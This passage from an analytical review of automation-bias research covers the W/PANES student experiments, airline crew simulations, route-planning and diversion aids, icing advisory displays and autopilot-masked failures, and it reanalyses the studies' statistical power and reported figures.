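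If goals were what helped the students, they could also explain the pilots' result. Someone told to account for "performance" must decide what that includes. For students on W/PANES, it could only mean tracking the target and pressing the right buttons, but for a pilot it might mean flying smoothly, following procedures or responding promptly to an engine fire. Pilots who took it to mean responding promptly would have had an added reason to shut down the engine quickly.

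The simplest explanation for the difference is the small number of pilots. Suppose that accountability had the same effect on pilots as on students, and that the effect was 0.66 standard deviations, just large enough for the student experiment to detect reliably. An experiment with 25 pilots would have detected it only about 35% of the time. The two experiments might therefore well have produced one significant and one non-significant result even if pilots and students respond to accountability in the same way.

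This calculation does not show that pilots and students respond in the same way. The pilots' failures were harder to see than a gauge in a red zone, and more effort might not have helped a pilot who had misremembered a clearance. But the evidence is too weak to conclude that accountability works for novices but not for professionals. A better test would give a larger group of pilots the same set of instructions as the students, with each group accountable for a different part of the flight. It would also ask all of them, before they knew how well they had done, how accountable they felt.

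### Later experiments

Researchers outside the Ames and Chicago group have tested accountability on quite different tasks. Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, had 52 undergraduates identify targets in a visual search that simulated combat. In real combat, identification mistakes can mean missing an enemy or firing on one's own side. The students had help from an automated aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time, and some were accountable while others were not.

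According to Wilkins, accountability reduced both omission and commission errors in this experiment and improved performance. This supports the W/PANES result with evidence from a different laboratory and task. But the participants were again students, and their aid was wrong at least one time in five, so anyone who began checking it would soon have found errors and had reason to keep checking.

Wilkins was concerned that the researcher had been present as an authority figure in earlier accountability experiments. People tend to comply with authority, so participants may have worked harder because the researcher was there. He therefore tested 40 people without an authority figure supervising them. They played a computer game in which they could share resources with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and half believed that nobody was collecting data.

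León, Chiou and Wilkins (2021), in *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, reported that the accountable players took longer to make decisions and shared more resources. Their own scores were lower, but their automated partners' scores were higher. Wilkins's thesis also reported no significant difference between the groups in the combined score of player and partner.

These results provide little evidence about automation bias, because the game did not test whether players would follow a wrong directive or miss an unannounced event. Players may have taken longer to decide because they were thinking more carefully, but they may also have been wondering which choice would sound best in the interview.

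The players' answers afterwards are more relevant to the pilot experiment. León and colleagues found no difference between the groups in how prepared people felt to justify their decisions, even though the accountable group had behaved differently. In the pilot experiment, pilots who felt more accountable made fewer errors, but the instruction to be accountable had no significant effect. Feeling prepared to justify a decision differs somewhat from feeling accountable for it, since a careless person may also feel prepared. Still, the result is a reason not to treat people's reports of their accountability as a substitute for manipulating it.

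Wilkins also noted that nobody knew how long the effects of accountability last, because most of the experiments were short. The students who used W/PANES needed to stay careful for one session, but an airline would need the effect to last through months of flights on which the automation worked properly and nobody asked the pilots to explain anything.

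## Two-person crews, training and prompts to verify

Airline pilots fly in pairs, so a second pilot watching the same instruments can catch the first one's errors. The Chicago and Ames researchers tested whether this protects against automation bias and found little sign that it does. Pairs of students made about as many errors as students working alone, and only two of the airline crews at Ames left a working engine running after a false fire warning. The researchers also tried training and an on-screen reminder to verify the automation. Students followed fewer false directives after training that described omission and commission errors, but neither the training nor the reminder reduced the number of unannounced events they missed.

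### Students alone and in pairs

Skitka, Mosier, Burdick and Rosenblatt published the student experiment in 2000 as *Automation bias and errors*, and Skitka gave the details in her report to NASA. Of the 144 students who used W/PANES, 48 worked alone and 96 in pairs. All of them had the automated monitoring aid, which failed to announce six events and gave six false directives over four simulated flights.

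The researchers randomly assigned one student in each pair to be the pilot and the other to be the co-pilot. The pilot tracked the moving target and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch the gauges and the map while solving as many of 75 two-digit multiplication problems as possible, which stood in for a real co-pilot's navigation and radio work. Both students learned all the tasks, and the researchers told them they shared responsibility for monitoring.

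The students received one of three kinds of training. With normal training, they learned that they could check the aid's directives against the gauges and the map. With verification training, they learned that they must check every directive. With automation bias training, they learned the same rule, and the researchers also explained that people tend to rely too much on automated aids, described omission and commission errors, and told them how to avoid both. For half of the students, the aid also displayed the word "Verify" with each directive.

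On average, a pair or solo student missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events (31%, omission errors) and followed 3.25 of the six false directives (54%, commission errors). Skitka found that having a second person had no significant effect on either type of error. Training and the prompt didn't affect omission errors either, and only training affected commission errors.

One other figure in the report must be wrong. Skitka wrote that 51% of participants made at least one omission error and that fewer than 30% made three or more. For the average to reach 1.85 with those percentages, a minority would have had to miss nearly everything, and the standard deviation would have been at least 2.0, but she gave it as 1.81. The calculations below use the averages and standard deviations, which are at least compatible with each other.

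### What a second person could achieve

Suppose that each of two people misses 31% of the unannounced events, and that one person's misses are unrelated to the other's. The chance that both miss the same event is

0.31 × 0.31 ≈ 0.10.

A pair would then miss about 0.6 of the six events, about two-thirds fewer than the 1.85 for one person.

This slightly understates the expected benefit, because the 31% already includes the pairs. If individuals missed 43% of the events and independent pairs missed 0.43², or about 19%, the two groups would average 31%. Individuals would miss about 2.6 events and pairs about 1.1. Independent monitoring should therefore have produced a gap of 1.3 to 1.5 events, depending on the calculation.

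The weak point is the assumption of independence. Two people watching the same screen will tend to miss the same things, because some events are harder to see than others. Imagine that both people miss two of the six events 80% of the time and the other four only 6% of the time. Each person still misses about 31% overall. But the pair would miss

2 × 0.80² + 4 × 0.06² ≈ 1.3 events,

or more than twice as many as the simple calculation predicts. The second person would mostly catch the easy events, which the first was unlikely to miss anyway.

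The same distraction can also take up a whole crew's attention, so that no one catches a problem that any of the pilots could have noticed. NASA researchers studying cockpit distractions cited the December 1972 crash of a Lockheed L-1011, whose crew was preoccupied with a faulty landing gear light and did not notice that someone had accidentally disconnected the autopilot. In another accident, the crew of a DC-9 was so occupied with an unstable approach that it landed with the wheels up.

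The student experiment made it especially hard for the second person to help. The co-pilot was doing arithmetic and couldn't press the buttons, so if only the co-pilot noticed a gauge in the red zone, he or she had to tell the pilot, who had to find and press the right button. In the earlier W/PANES experiment, a gauge returned to normal after ten seconds. If the same limit applied here, a co-pilot who looked up from a multiplication problem several seconds late might have seen the event and still failed to prevent an error.

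A false directive gave the co-pilot even less chance to help. The pilot could press the button as soon as the message appeared, while the co-pilot had to check the message, see that it was wrong and object before the pilot acted. The redundancy calculation doesn't apply here because it assumes that one person's correct observation is enough, but a co-pilot who knows the directive is wrong still has to stop the pilot from following it.

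### How company changes effort

The calculation also assumes that people watch as carefully in a pair as they do alone. Research on social loafing gives reason to doubt this. In the work by Harkins and Szymanski that Skitka cited, people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors when watching for flashes and thought of only 75% as many uses for a common object.

Loafing on that scale could cancel the benefit of a second monitor. A pair would miss 31% of the events, the same share as one person, if each member missed about 56% (0.56² ≈ 0.31), which is 1.8 times the rate for one person alone. That would require a large loss of effort, but no larger than Harkins and Szymanski observed.

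Each student can leave an event to the automated aid as well as to the partner, and both students may assume that the aid would already have sent a message about any event that needed attention. The experiment did not measure how hard each member of a pair monitored, so it cannot show whether the benefit of a second person was cancelled by loafing, by the multiplication problems or by partners missing the same events.

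The presence of other people can also improve performance, an effect psychologists call social facilitation. In a 1920 experiment by Floyd Allport, 93% of participants produced more word associations when others were present. But in some later experiments, people did worse at unfamiliar or complicated tasks when they had company. Robert Zajonc proposed in 1965 that the presence of others strengthens whatever response comes most readily, whether or not it is right.

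Skitka reasoned that if the students' dominant response was to watch the instruments and respond correctly, a partner should make them more vigilant. Zajonc's theory predicts the opposite if their dominant response was to press whichever button the aid indicated. Students given normal training followed most of the false directives, so the second possibility is at least as plausible. The theory is hard to test here because it could explain either an improvement or a decline unless researchers establish the dominant response beforehand.

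### What the missing effect rules out

The experiment was large enough to detect the full benefit of independent monitors, but not a modest one. With 48 individuals and 48 pairs, the standard error of the difference in omission errors is

1.81 × √(1/48 + 1/48) ≈ 0.37 events.

The experiment had about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 1.0 event, and would almost certainly have detected a difference of 1.3 to 1.5 events.

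If the two groups had exactly the same average, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −0.7 to 0.7 events, so a second person could have prevented up to about 40% of the omission errors. For commission errors, the interval would be about −0.8 to 0.8, so a second person could have reduced or increased them by up to nearly a quarter.

These limits assume that pairs and individuals had equal averages, but Skitka did not report the two averages separately. She found no significant difference, which means only that the observed difference was smaller than about 0.7 events. If pairs missed 0.7 fewer events in the experiment, the data would still be compatible with a true benefit as large as 1.4. The journal article's conclusion that teams and individuals were equally likely to make errors suggests a smaller gap, but the significance test alone doesn't show that they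 were equal.

A worthwhile benefit could easily have gone undetected. If co-pilots had caught one in five of the events their pilots would otherwise have missed, the pairs would have missed about 0.37 fewer events on average. An experiment of this size would then have had only about a 17% chance of producing a significant result. The data are much stronger evidence against a second person being a near-complete safeguard than against a second person helping at all.

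### Training that described the errors

Automation bias training produced the only improvement in the student experiment. The averages below are out of six false directives.

| Training | Average number followed | Standard deviation | Share followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal: students could verify | 3.84 | 1.61 | 64% |
| Verification: students must verify | 3.31 | 2.12 | 55% |
| Automation bias: students learned about the errors and must verify | 2.59 | 1.72 | 43% |

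The effect was probably weaker than Skitka's main test suggests. She reported an *F* statistic of 12.80 for the effect of training. This statistic divides the variation between groups by the variation within them. With 32 pairs or individuals in each training group, the averages give a figure of about 12.6 for the variation between groups, and the standard deviations give about 3.35 for the variation within them. The ratio is therefore

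12.6 / 3.35 ≈ 3.8.

The report may have printed the numerator of *F* instead of *F* itself. The other factors in the design could have accounted for some of the variation within the training groups, which would raise *F*, but Skitka found that none of them had an effect. An *F* of 3.8 is still statistically significant. If training made no difference, differences at least this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time, while differences large enough to give an *F* of 12.80 would almost never arise by chance.

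The corrected figure matters most for the comparisons between individual types of training:

| Comparison | Reduction in false directives followed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias training instead of normal training | 1.25 | 0.4 to 2.1 |
| Automation bias training instead of verification training | 0.72 | −0.2 to 1.7 |
| Verification training instead of normal training | 0.53 | −0.4 to 1.5 |

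Skitka concluded that automation bias training worked better than either normal training or telling students they must verify, and that telling them had no impact. The standard deviations support only the advantage over normal training. Telling students they must verify may have helped somewhat, and explaining the errors may have added little or a great deal to that benefit.

Scores also varied most in the group that had to verify. Some students may have followed the order strictly while others soon stopped checking, which would produce both very low and very high scores. With groups this small, the greater spread could also be due to chance. An average improvement of half a directive might mean that everyone checked slightly more or that a few students checked everything, and a record of when each student checked the gauges would help show which.

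In the crew experiment, students with normal training followed nearly two-thirds of the false directives, very close to the 65% followed by students with the aid in the first W/PANES experiment. They did so even though the researchers had emphasized to every student that the job was to perform correctly and accurately. This suggests that stating the goal is not enough, and that accountability for accuracy helped students by doing more than giving them a goal. The evidence is weak, though, because the crew experiment had no comparison group without the emphasis on accuracy.

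Automation bias training may also have changed what the students thought the experiment was about. Someone who hears a description of commission errors just before using an automated aid can guess that false directives are coming, which would make almost anyone more careful for the next few minutes. To find out whether the lesson lasts, researchers would have to train people long before testing them, preferably in a test session that seemed to be about something else.

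A fair assessment of the training would also measure how well students responded to correct directives, but Skitka's report does not give those figures for the crew experiment. Students who ignored the aid would avoid every commission error but lose its help with the events it handled correctly. Teaching students to check the aid would be more valuable than teaching them only to distrust it, although both would reduce the number of false directives they followed.

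### Why the training did not help with missed events

The trained students knew about omission errors too, and the researchers had told them to monitor the instruments even when the aid was silent. They still did not miss significantly fewer unannounced events than the others.

Avoiding the two errors requires different habits. A student who has learned to distrust the aid can apply that lesson whenever a message appears, which helps with false directives. An unannounced event comes with no such reminder, so the student has to keep checking the gauges and the map throughout the session. Understanding the danger doesn't give the student more time to check them, because the student also has to track a target that never stops moving.

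In a 1998 conference summary, the researchers reported the opposite result, that the training reduced students' omission errors. This is almost certainly a slip. In her report, Skitka gives the averages and the statistical test for commission errors and states separately that training had no effect on omission errors. The abstract of her journal article matches the report, and there is no sign of another student experiment that could explain the difference.

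Skitka told Aviation Today in 2000 that the most immediate action available was to point out the potential errors during training. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review, concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The results from students are consistent with both positions. Students who had received the best training still followed 43% of the false directives, so it did not prevent the bias, but they followed about a third fewer than students with normal training. If that effect lasted, it would be a worthwhile improvement for a short explanation.

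### A prompt on every message

The "Verify" prompt took the students almost no effort to read and appeared exactly when they needed to check a directive, but it had no significant effect on commission errors. It could hardly have reduced omission errors, because it appeared only with the aid's messages, and the aid gave no message in the events where omission errors could occur.

A likely weakness is that the prompt accompanied every directive, correct or not, so it did not help students decide which ones to doubt. After a few unnecessary checks of correct directives, they could easily have stopped noticing the word. A prompt that appeared only when the aid was uncertain would be more informative, but the aid would have to detect when its directives might be wrong, and students might take the absence of a prompt as a guarantee.

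With 48 pairs or individuals in each condition, the experiment could have missed a modest effect of the prompt or of a second person. An average reduction of half a false directive had only about a one-in-four chance of reaching statistical significance. Designers can reasonably conclude that adding the word "Verify" is not a powerful remedy, but they can't conclude that it has no effect.

In their 2017 review, Mosier and colleagues nevertheless listed requiring people to verify automated information as an effective way to reduce automation bias. The design of this requirement may matter. In the student experiment, the aid accepted a button press even if the student had not looked at anything. A stricter system could block the response until the user had opened the relevant reading or entered its value. Entering the value would be the better test, because some students in the Berlin experiments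 opened the necessary readings without taking in what they showed. In an emergency, however, a forced check would delay pilots responding to a real warning.

### Airline crews at Ames

Professional pilots, unlike pairs of students, have practice working together. They divide duties, call out important changes and learn to question each other. Mosier, Skitka, Dunbar and McDonnell therefore tested 48 glass-cockpit pilots at Ames in a study published in 2001. The flights included the false engine fire warning from the solo experiment. The researchers also tested training about automation bias and prompts on the display to verify automated information.

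All 48 pilots flew in two-person crews, which would have made 24 crews. Later summaries compare these crews with solo performers, which can wrongly suggest that some of the 48 flew alone. Skitka, who worked on both the Ames simulation and the student experiment, stated in her report that the simulation had no matching group of solo pilots. She gave this as the main reason for comparing pairs and individuals in the student experiment. The solo airline pilots available for comparison were the 25 in the experiment published in 1998.

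The crews and solo pilots flew in separate experiments, and pilots were not randomly assigned to fly alone or with a colleague, so the two groups may have differed in experience, equipment or instructions. Any training and prompts that the crews received should have helped them, so their continued errors are not simply due to a comparison that favoured the solo pilots. But if the crews' flights were harder, that could have hidden a benefit of having a second pilot.

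The false fire warning provides the clearest result. Mosier and colleagues reported that two crews left the engine running. If the other 22 mistakenly shut it down, the error rate was 92%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 73% to 99%. All or nearly all of the solo pilots had made the same error. Even if all of them did, the two exceptions among the crews are weak evidence that a second pilot helps. If crews and solo pilots were equally likely to make the error, both exceptions would be crews about 23% of the time.

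The result also helps to explain why only six of the twelve crews in the 1992 simulation shut down the engine named in the fire warning. Pilots in both studies had a colleague to consult, yet nearly all the later crews shut down the engine. Eight crews across the two studies left it running, six of them in 1992. If crews in both studies had been equally likely to do so, at least six of the eight would have been 1992 crews less than 1% of the time. Having a second pilot is therefore unlikely to be the main reason the 1992 crews were cautious. The serious trouble with their other engine is a better explanation, although the simulators and procedures also differed.

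A fire warning may be an especially poor test of whether two pilots can correct each other. Both have drilled the same response, and both see the same message at the same moment. If one starts the shutdown, the other may see it as good teamwork, and each pilot's readiness to act may reassure the other that the fire is real. To check the decision independently, a pilot has to look at something other than the warning that prompted it. Many crew members remembered signs of fire that had never appeared, as the solo pilots had.

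### What the crews could not show

For quiet failures, a second pilot has a better chance of helping, because one pilot who notices a wrong altitude can usually correct it before any harm occurs. The solo pilots missed an average of about 1.6 of their three quiet failures (altitude, heading and radio). Two independent pilots with the same miss rates would together miss

0.44² + 0.48² + 0.71² ≈ 0.9 failures.

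If the crews had faced those same three failures, a comparison of 24 crews with 25 solo pilots would have had roughly an 80% chance of detecting this reduction, but would probably have missed a reduction half as large. The persistence of errors in crews therefore suggests that the two pilots do not monitor almost independently, but the second pilot could still catch a useful share of the failures.

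The study was less able to test training and prompts because it had only 24 crews, which allows at most 12 per group in an even split. The researchers found that errors persisted despite both. Among the students, the difference between automation bias training and normal training was about 0.75 standard deviations. With 12 crews per group, an effect of that size among the pilots would have had less than a 50% chance of reaching statistical significance, and a smaller chance if the researchers divided the crews among three kinds of training.

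The false fire warning could not have shown a benefit of training, because only two crews kept the engine running. Even if both had received training, that would happen by chance about 24% of the time, assuming half of all the crews were trained. Results varied more on the quiet failures, but these tested omission errors, which training had not reduced among students either. The pilots' results therefore don't contradict the improvement in the students' commission errors, but they show that the training did not come close to solving the problem for professionals.

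Other research offers limited help in judging how well two pilots back each other up. Jarvis (2017) observed in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit* that most studies of instrument monitoring had looked at individual pilots while they were flying the aircraft, even though regulators were calling for crews to monitor better. A stronger version of the Ames study would randomly assign pilots to fly alone or in crews and track the eyes of both crew members. The eye tracking would show whether both were looking at the same display when they missed a failure, or whether each had left the monitoring to the other.

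Such an experiment could also test a different division of work, in which one pilot handles the EICAS message while the other reads the engine temperature and other indicators aloud before either touches the controls. When both pilots respond to the message, both can be misled if it is wrong. With the work divided, the second pilot's judgment would depend less on the message, and the pair would come closer to the independent monitors that the redundancy calculation assumes.

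## Other simulator experiments that gave pilots faulty advice or hidden failures

No team outside the original group appears to have published a direct replication of the Ames experiments, with the same false engine fire message and the same three unannounced failures. The 2001 study of two-pilot crews comes closest because it reused the fire message, but Mosier and Skitka worked on it too. Other researchers have tested the same idea with different tasks, in which a computer recommended a bad route or airport, an icing system gave pilots wrong information, or an autopilot hid a failing engine.

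These experiments can show whether pilots act on wrong advice in other situations, but they can't confirm the Ames error rates, which depend on the events the researchers chose. Several also compared pilots who had the automation with pilots who faced the same problem without it, which the Ames experiment with solo pilots did not do.

### A poor route from a flight-planning computer

The earliest of these experiments was published four years before the solo-pilot results. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) asked 30 airline pilots to reroute a flight already in the air. The pilots had flown an average of 9,300 hours for airlines. They used a desktop program that showed a map of the current weather and a one-hour forecast, and calculated the fuel and arrival time for any route.

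The researchers randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions. With the sketching version, pilots drew their own routes by clicking on navigation points. The constraints version could also find a route on request, within the pilot's limits on turbulence and rain. In the automatic version, the computer suggested a route as soon as the problem appeared, and pilots could also use the other tools.

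Every pilot worked through the same four cases. The researchers designed the third to expose a weakness in the program, which treated the weather forecast as certain. The flight was going from Cheyenne to San Antonio, with thunderstorms scattered across its path, some too tall to fly over. The automatic version suggested an eastern route between two severe storms that could easily grow and merge, although a western route was safer.

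| Version | Chose the poor eastern route | Explored more than one general direction in detail |
|---|---|---|
| Sketching | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Constraints | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Automatic | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Even in the automatic group, most pilots rejected the suggestion, whereas all or nearly all of the solo pilots in the Ames experiment shut down a working engine. But the automatic group had only ten pilots, and the 95% confidence interval for the share who accepted the suggestion runs from 12% to 74%. It is also uncertain how much the suggestion influenced them. One pilot in the sketching group chose the eastern route without any prompting, compared with four in the automatic group, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 30% of the time.

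The first case gives firmer evidence that the computer influenced the pilots. All 30 flew north around a storm, but 18 of the 20 who could get a route from the computer took the one it proposed, which passed close to the storm. Only two of the ten pilots in the sketching group chose that route, and six stayed farther north. A difference this large would rarely occur by chance. Both routes were acceptable, so nobody made an error. But since pilots took a reasonable route from the computer so readily, some would probably take an unreasonable one too.

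Layton and colleagues attributed the difference to what the task led pilots to look at. To draw a northern route, a pilot had to choose each leg in turn, which at one point meant zooming in where the shorter path passed close to the forecast storm. Pilots who saw this began to wonder what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Pilots who received a finished route usually looked at it on the national map, where it seemed fine.

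The researchers were therefore dissatisfied with "overreliance" as an explanation, and the third case supported their doubts. Nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group worked out alternatives in detail, more than in either of the other groups. Several of those who chose the poor route had considered the western one but rejected it because of moderate turbulence near the end of the flight. Seeing no other option, they returned to the computer's suggestion without examining its risks as closely as they had the western route's.

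These pilots looked at plenty of other information, which doesn't fit the idea that people use an automated cue as a replacement for doing so. They held the alternative to a stricter standard than the suggestion, so they chose the suggestion. A reminder to consider other routes would have done little for them, because they had already done so. Having to list what could go wrong with the suggested route might have helped them more.

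One of these pilots said in the debriefing that he preferred the western route to the one he had selected. At Ames, the judgments pilots gave in questionnaires similarly differed from their actions. However, a pilot in the sketching group also chose the eastern route and then said the western one was clearly better, so people can make this mistake without a computer's suggestion.

The sketching group also chose some poor routes. In the second case, four of its ten pilots flew into headwinds on a southern route that took about eight minutes longer and used 3% more fuel. Of the 20 pilots who could ask the computer for a route, only one went south. In the third case, one sketching pilot went so far around the storms that he used 24% more fuel than the western route required. The aid improved most decisions but made some worse, as in the student experiments at Chicago.

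Layton and colleagues found no apparent relationship between pilots' performance and their flying experience. This agrees with the 1998 Ames result but adds only a little evidence, because the experiment had 30 pilots spread over three versions of the program and could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

### A diversion assistant that ignored other traffic

Thirty years later, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) described a similar test in *Beyond Recommendations*, in which pilots had to choose an airport. They recruited 32 professional pilots, nearly all first officers, from four German airlines. Each pilot used an Airbus A320 simulator with an assistant running on a tablet beside it. The researchers presented the assistant as AI, although it ranked airports with a scoring formula they had tuned by hand.

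Eight pilots used each of four versions. One recommended up to three airports after an emergency. Another made no recommendations but pointed out possible problems, such as a wet runway, at nearby airports throughout the flight. A third combined the two, and the last displayed only the basic information.

In the final scenario, a flight from Egypt was about an hour from Hamburg when a power failure closed the airport. The assistant's top recommendation was Hanover, the usual alternate, which was close and had good ground connections. But the assistant did not take traffic into account, and every other aircraft bound for Hamburg might go there too. In the real incident behind the scenario, Hanover had filled up. Four pilots who had helped the researchers prepare the scenarios raised this problem unprompted, so it was realistic to expect the other pilots to raise it too.

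Fourteen of the 32 pilots chose Hanover. Eight pilots used each version, and the number who chose Hanover ranged from one to six. Groups this small would differ at least that much by chance about 10% of the time, so the experiment can't establish which version led to the most reliance. Choosing Hanover also didn't always indicate reliance on the assistant, because pilots who asked about the airline's preference learned that Hanover was one of three airports it favoured.

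The pilots' spoken reasoning is more informative than the totals. All 16 pilots who received recommendations in this scenario also came up with their own options, but three then fell back on a recommended airport because none of their own options satisfied them. Some of Layton's pilots returned to the eastern route in a very similar way. This suggests that pilots can end up following a recommendation even when they start by thinking for themselves.

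The assistant explained its rankings by marking in yellow or red any requirement that an airport barely met or failed. An explanation can reveal a bad reason for a recommendation much more easily than a missing consideration. Pilots could not have learned of the problem with Hanover from these markings, because traffic was not one of the requirements. The researchers had told the pilots that the assistant considered only what the table displayed, but a pilot still had to think of traffic to notice that it was missing.

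### Icing advice that was wrong 30% of the time

The most damaging wrong advice in any of these experiments was about ice, which can make either the wing or the tailplane stall. A pilot recovers from a wing stall by lowering the nose and adding power, but from a tailplane stall by pulling back and retracting the flaps, so mistaking one for the other makes the problem worse.

Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, tested two kinds of automated aid for responding to icing. A status display showed pilots where the ice was but let them decide how to respond, while a command display showed them what to do. The researchers assigned nine pilots to each display and nine to a group with no aid.

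*Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) described the flights and reported how often the pilots stalled. Each of the 27 commercial pilots flew 20 landing approaches in a moving simulator that reproduced the shaking of an iced aircraft. Eight approaches had ice on the wing, eight had ice on the tailplane and four had none. The aid's information was right 70% of the time.

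| Information from the aid | Approaches ending in a stall |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Accurate | 18% |
| Inaccurate | 89% |

Because one group flew without the aid, the experiment shows how much harm the wrong information caused. It nearly tripled the stall rate. Accurate information helped, but by much less. If the aid was right on 70% of the approaches these figures cover, pilots who had it would have stalled on

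0.70 × 18% + 0.30 × 89% ≈ 39%

of them, compared with 30% for pilots without it. On average, they would have been better off with no aid at all.

Accurate information lowered the stall rate by about 12 percentage points and inaccurate information raised it by about 59, so an icing aid would have to be right about 83% of the time to prevent as many stalls as it causes. This break-even point is close to the 80% implied by the W/PANES student data and well above the 65% that Rein and colleagues estimated from a mixture of tasks. The estimate is uncertain because the 30% baseline stall rate comes from only nine unaided pilots.

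The stall rates also give a rough idea of how many pilots acted on the wrong information. Suppose that those who disregarded it stalled 30% of the time, as the unaided pilots did, and that those who acted on it always stalled. Then the share who acted on it was

(89 − 30) / (100 − 30) ≈ 84%.

If acting on the wrong information did not always cause a stall, the share must have been even higher. The estimate would be too high if wrong information harmed even the pilots who rejected it, for example by slowing them down.

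This rate of reliance is close to the Ames result for the false fire message and about twice the 40% who accepted the poor route in Layton's automatic group. Time pressure is a plausible reason for the difference. Pilots choosing a route could compare options for several minutes, while pilots near a stall on approach or facing a fire warning feel they must act at once. But the experiments differ in many other ways, and none of them gave pilots the same wrong advice with different amounts of time to respond.

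The icing pilots also had less to check the advice against. Bragg and colleagues described a survey in which 93% of the 386 regional airline pilots who responded said they detected ice mainly by looking for it, but the crew cannot see the tailplane from the cockpit. Pilots could feel the aircraft shaking and notice how it handled, but they had to interpret those signs in a hurry. At Ames, a pilot could read the engine temperature and see that it was normal. The icing results therefore confirm that wrong automated advice can greatly harm trained pilots' performance, but they are weaker evidence that pilots neglect information that plainly proves the advice wrong.

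### Status displays, command displays and confidence

Wrong information was most harmful when it came as a command and the icing conditions were unfamiliar. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be better for high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. A pilot who reads that there is ice on the tailplane still has to work out a response, and so has a little more chance to notice that something doesn't fit. The 1992 engine simulation had led to the same concern about checklists.

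Bragg and colleagues drew a more qualified conclusion from the same experiment. They suggested that command displays might be preferable when a pilot must respond immediately, even at the risk of some wrong actions, and status displays when there is more time or a wrong action would be very serious. A pilot on approach in an iced aircraft can easily face both a need to respond immediately and very serious consequences for a wrong action, so this rule would not always determine which display to install.

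The comparison also rests on two groups of nine pilots. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, found no similar difference between status and command displays in a second icing experiment. The first result may have come from which pilots were in each group, or details of the second experiment may have removed the difference. Either way, designers shouldn't count on a status display to protect pilots from wrong information, since even in the first experiment pilots did worse with an inaccurate status display than with no aid.

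In the second experiment, McGuirl and Sarter mainly tested a different remedy, a continually updated display of the aid's confidence in its own assessment. A pilot who knows only that an aid is right 70% of the time can't tell whether to believe it on a particular approach. Thirty instructor pilots flew 28 approaches each. Half saw the changing confidence, and the other half knew only how reliable the aid was overall.

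The pilots who saw the aid's confidence had significantly fewer stalls and were more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work. Reversing may be just as valuable as having fewer stalls, because a pilot who has acted on wrong advice can still recover. Both groups had the aid, so the difference comes from the extra information, not from having automation.

The confidence display may have helped because it changed with the advice, whereas the "Verify" prompt in the Chicago student experiment was constant. The experiments differ too much to prove this, since one tested students pressing buttons and the other tested instructors flying a simulator.

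A confidence display is only as good as the aid's ability to detect its own errors. Zhang and colleagues noted that AI models can be wrong with high confidence. Layton's route planner could have displayed low confidence in the eastern route if its programmers had included the uncertainty of the forecast. The diversion assistant would have displayed high confidence in Hanover because its scoring formula did not account for the other aircraft heading there. A false fire message could pose the same problem if it came from a faulty sensor that appeared to be working normally.

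### Failures that the autopilot hides

An autopilot can mislead pilots without giving them any advice. If one engine loses power, the aircraft tends to turn towards that side. The autopilot moves the controls to correct for this, so the aircraft keeps flying straight until the autopilot reaches its limit or someone switches it off.

*Pilot Detection of Masked Hazards and Failures in Manual and Automated Flight*, a master's thesis by van den Eijkel (2023), describes the loss of control of a China Airlines Boeing 747 in February 1985. The aircraft was cruising at 41,000 feet when its outermost right engine lost power. The autopilot steered against the resulting roll while the aircraft slowly lost speed. When the captain disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled over and fell 30,000 feet before the crew regained control. US investigators found that the autopilot had effectively hidden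 the approaching loss of control, and they listed overreliance on it, along with fatigue, among the major contributors.

Van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues (2025), in *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight*, tested whether pilots notice such problems sooner when they fly by hand. Twenty licensed pilots, nearly all of them captains or first officers, flew a simulated light twin-engine aircraft at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands. The simulator moved, and the autopilot moved the control column as it does in many real aircraft.

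In one scenario, the left engine lost all power over 60 seconds. In the other, ice built up and pushed the nose upwards, which would eventually lead to a stall. Neither problem triggered an alarm. Every pilot flew both scenarios by hand and on autopilot, in an order that varied between pilots, with four other flights mixed in. The researchers told the pilots that they were evaluating the simulator's realism and asked them to call out anything unusual.

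| Problem | Average time to notice on autopilot | Average time to notice by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual engine failure | 20.4 seconds | 20.8 seconds |
| Icing | 77.7 seconds | 69.8 seconds |

Flying by hand made no difference for the engine failure. With the autopilot on, 13 of the 20 pilots first noticed a falling engine pressure reading and five noticed the airspeed dropping. When flying by hand, 13 noticed the aircraft rolling and turning. The autopilot removed the most obvious physical sign but also gave the pilots more time to read the instruments, and these effects seem to have cancelled out.

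The icing produced a larger difference. On average, pilots noticed it eight seconds sooner when flying by hand, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. More importantly, on autopilot, eight of the 20 pilots did not notice the icing until the aircraft began to stall, compared with two when flying by hand. Since the same pilots flew both ways, the strength of this evidence depends on how many were late both times. The probability of a difference at least this lopsided arising by chance ranges from 3%, if both pilots who were late by hand were also late on autopilot, to 11%, if neither was.

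The two late detections in manual flight are surprising because the pilots were making the corrections themselves. Van den Eijkel and colleagues thought these pilots had pushed the nose down or adjusted the trim without noticing. A pilot's habits can apparently hide a slow change much as an autopilot can.

Of the pilots flying on autopilot, 13 kept their hands on the control column, and only two of them failed to notice the icing before the plane stalled. Six of the seven who did not hold the column missed it. The researchers did not tell anyone where to put their hands, so the pilots who held the column may also have been more careful in other ways. But the moving column was the main sign of what the autopilot was doing, which would explain the difference. Some newer airliners have controls that stay still when the autopilot acts, so their pilots would not get this warning.

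The Delft experiment comes closest to the comparison missing from the Ames experiment with solo pilots. Its results are much less one-sided than those of the first W/PANES experiment with students. Automating a task doesn't always make professionals slower to notice problems. The effect seems to depend on whether the problem appears on an instrument that the pilot now has more time to read.

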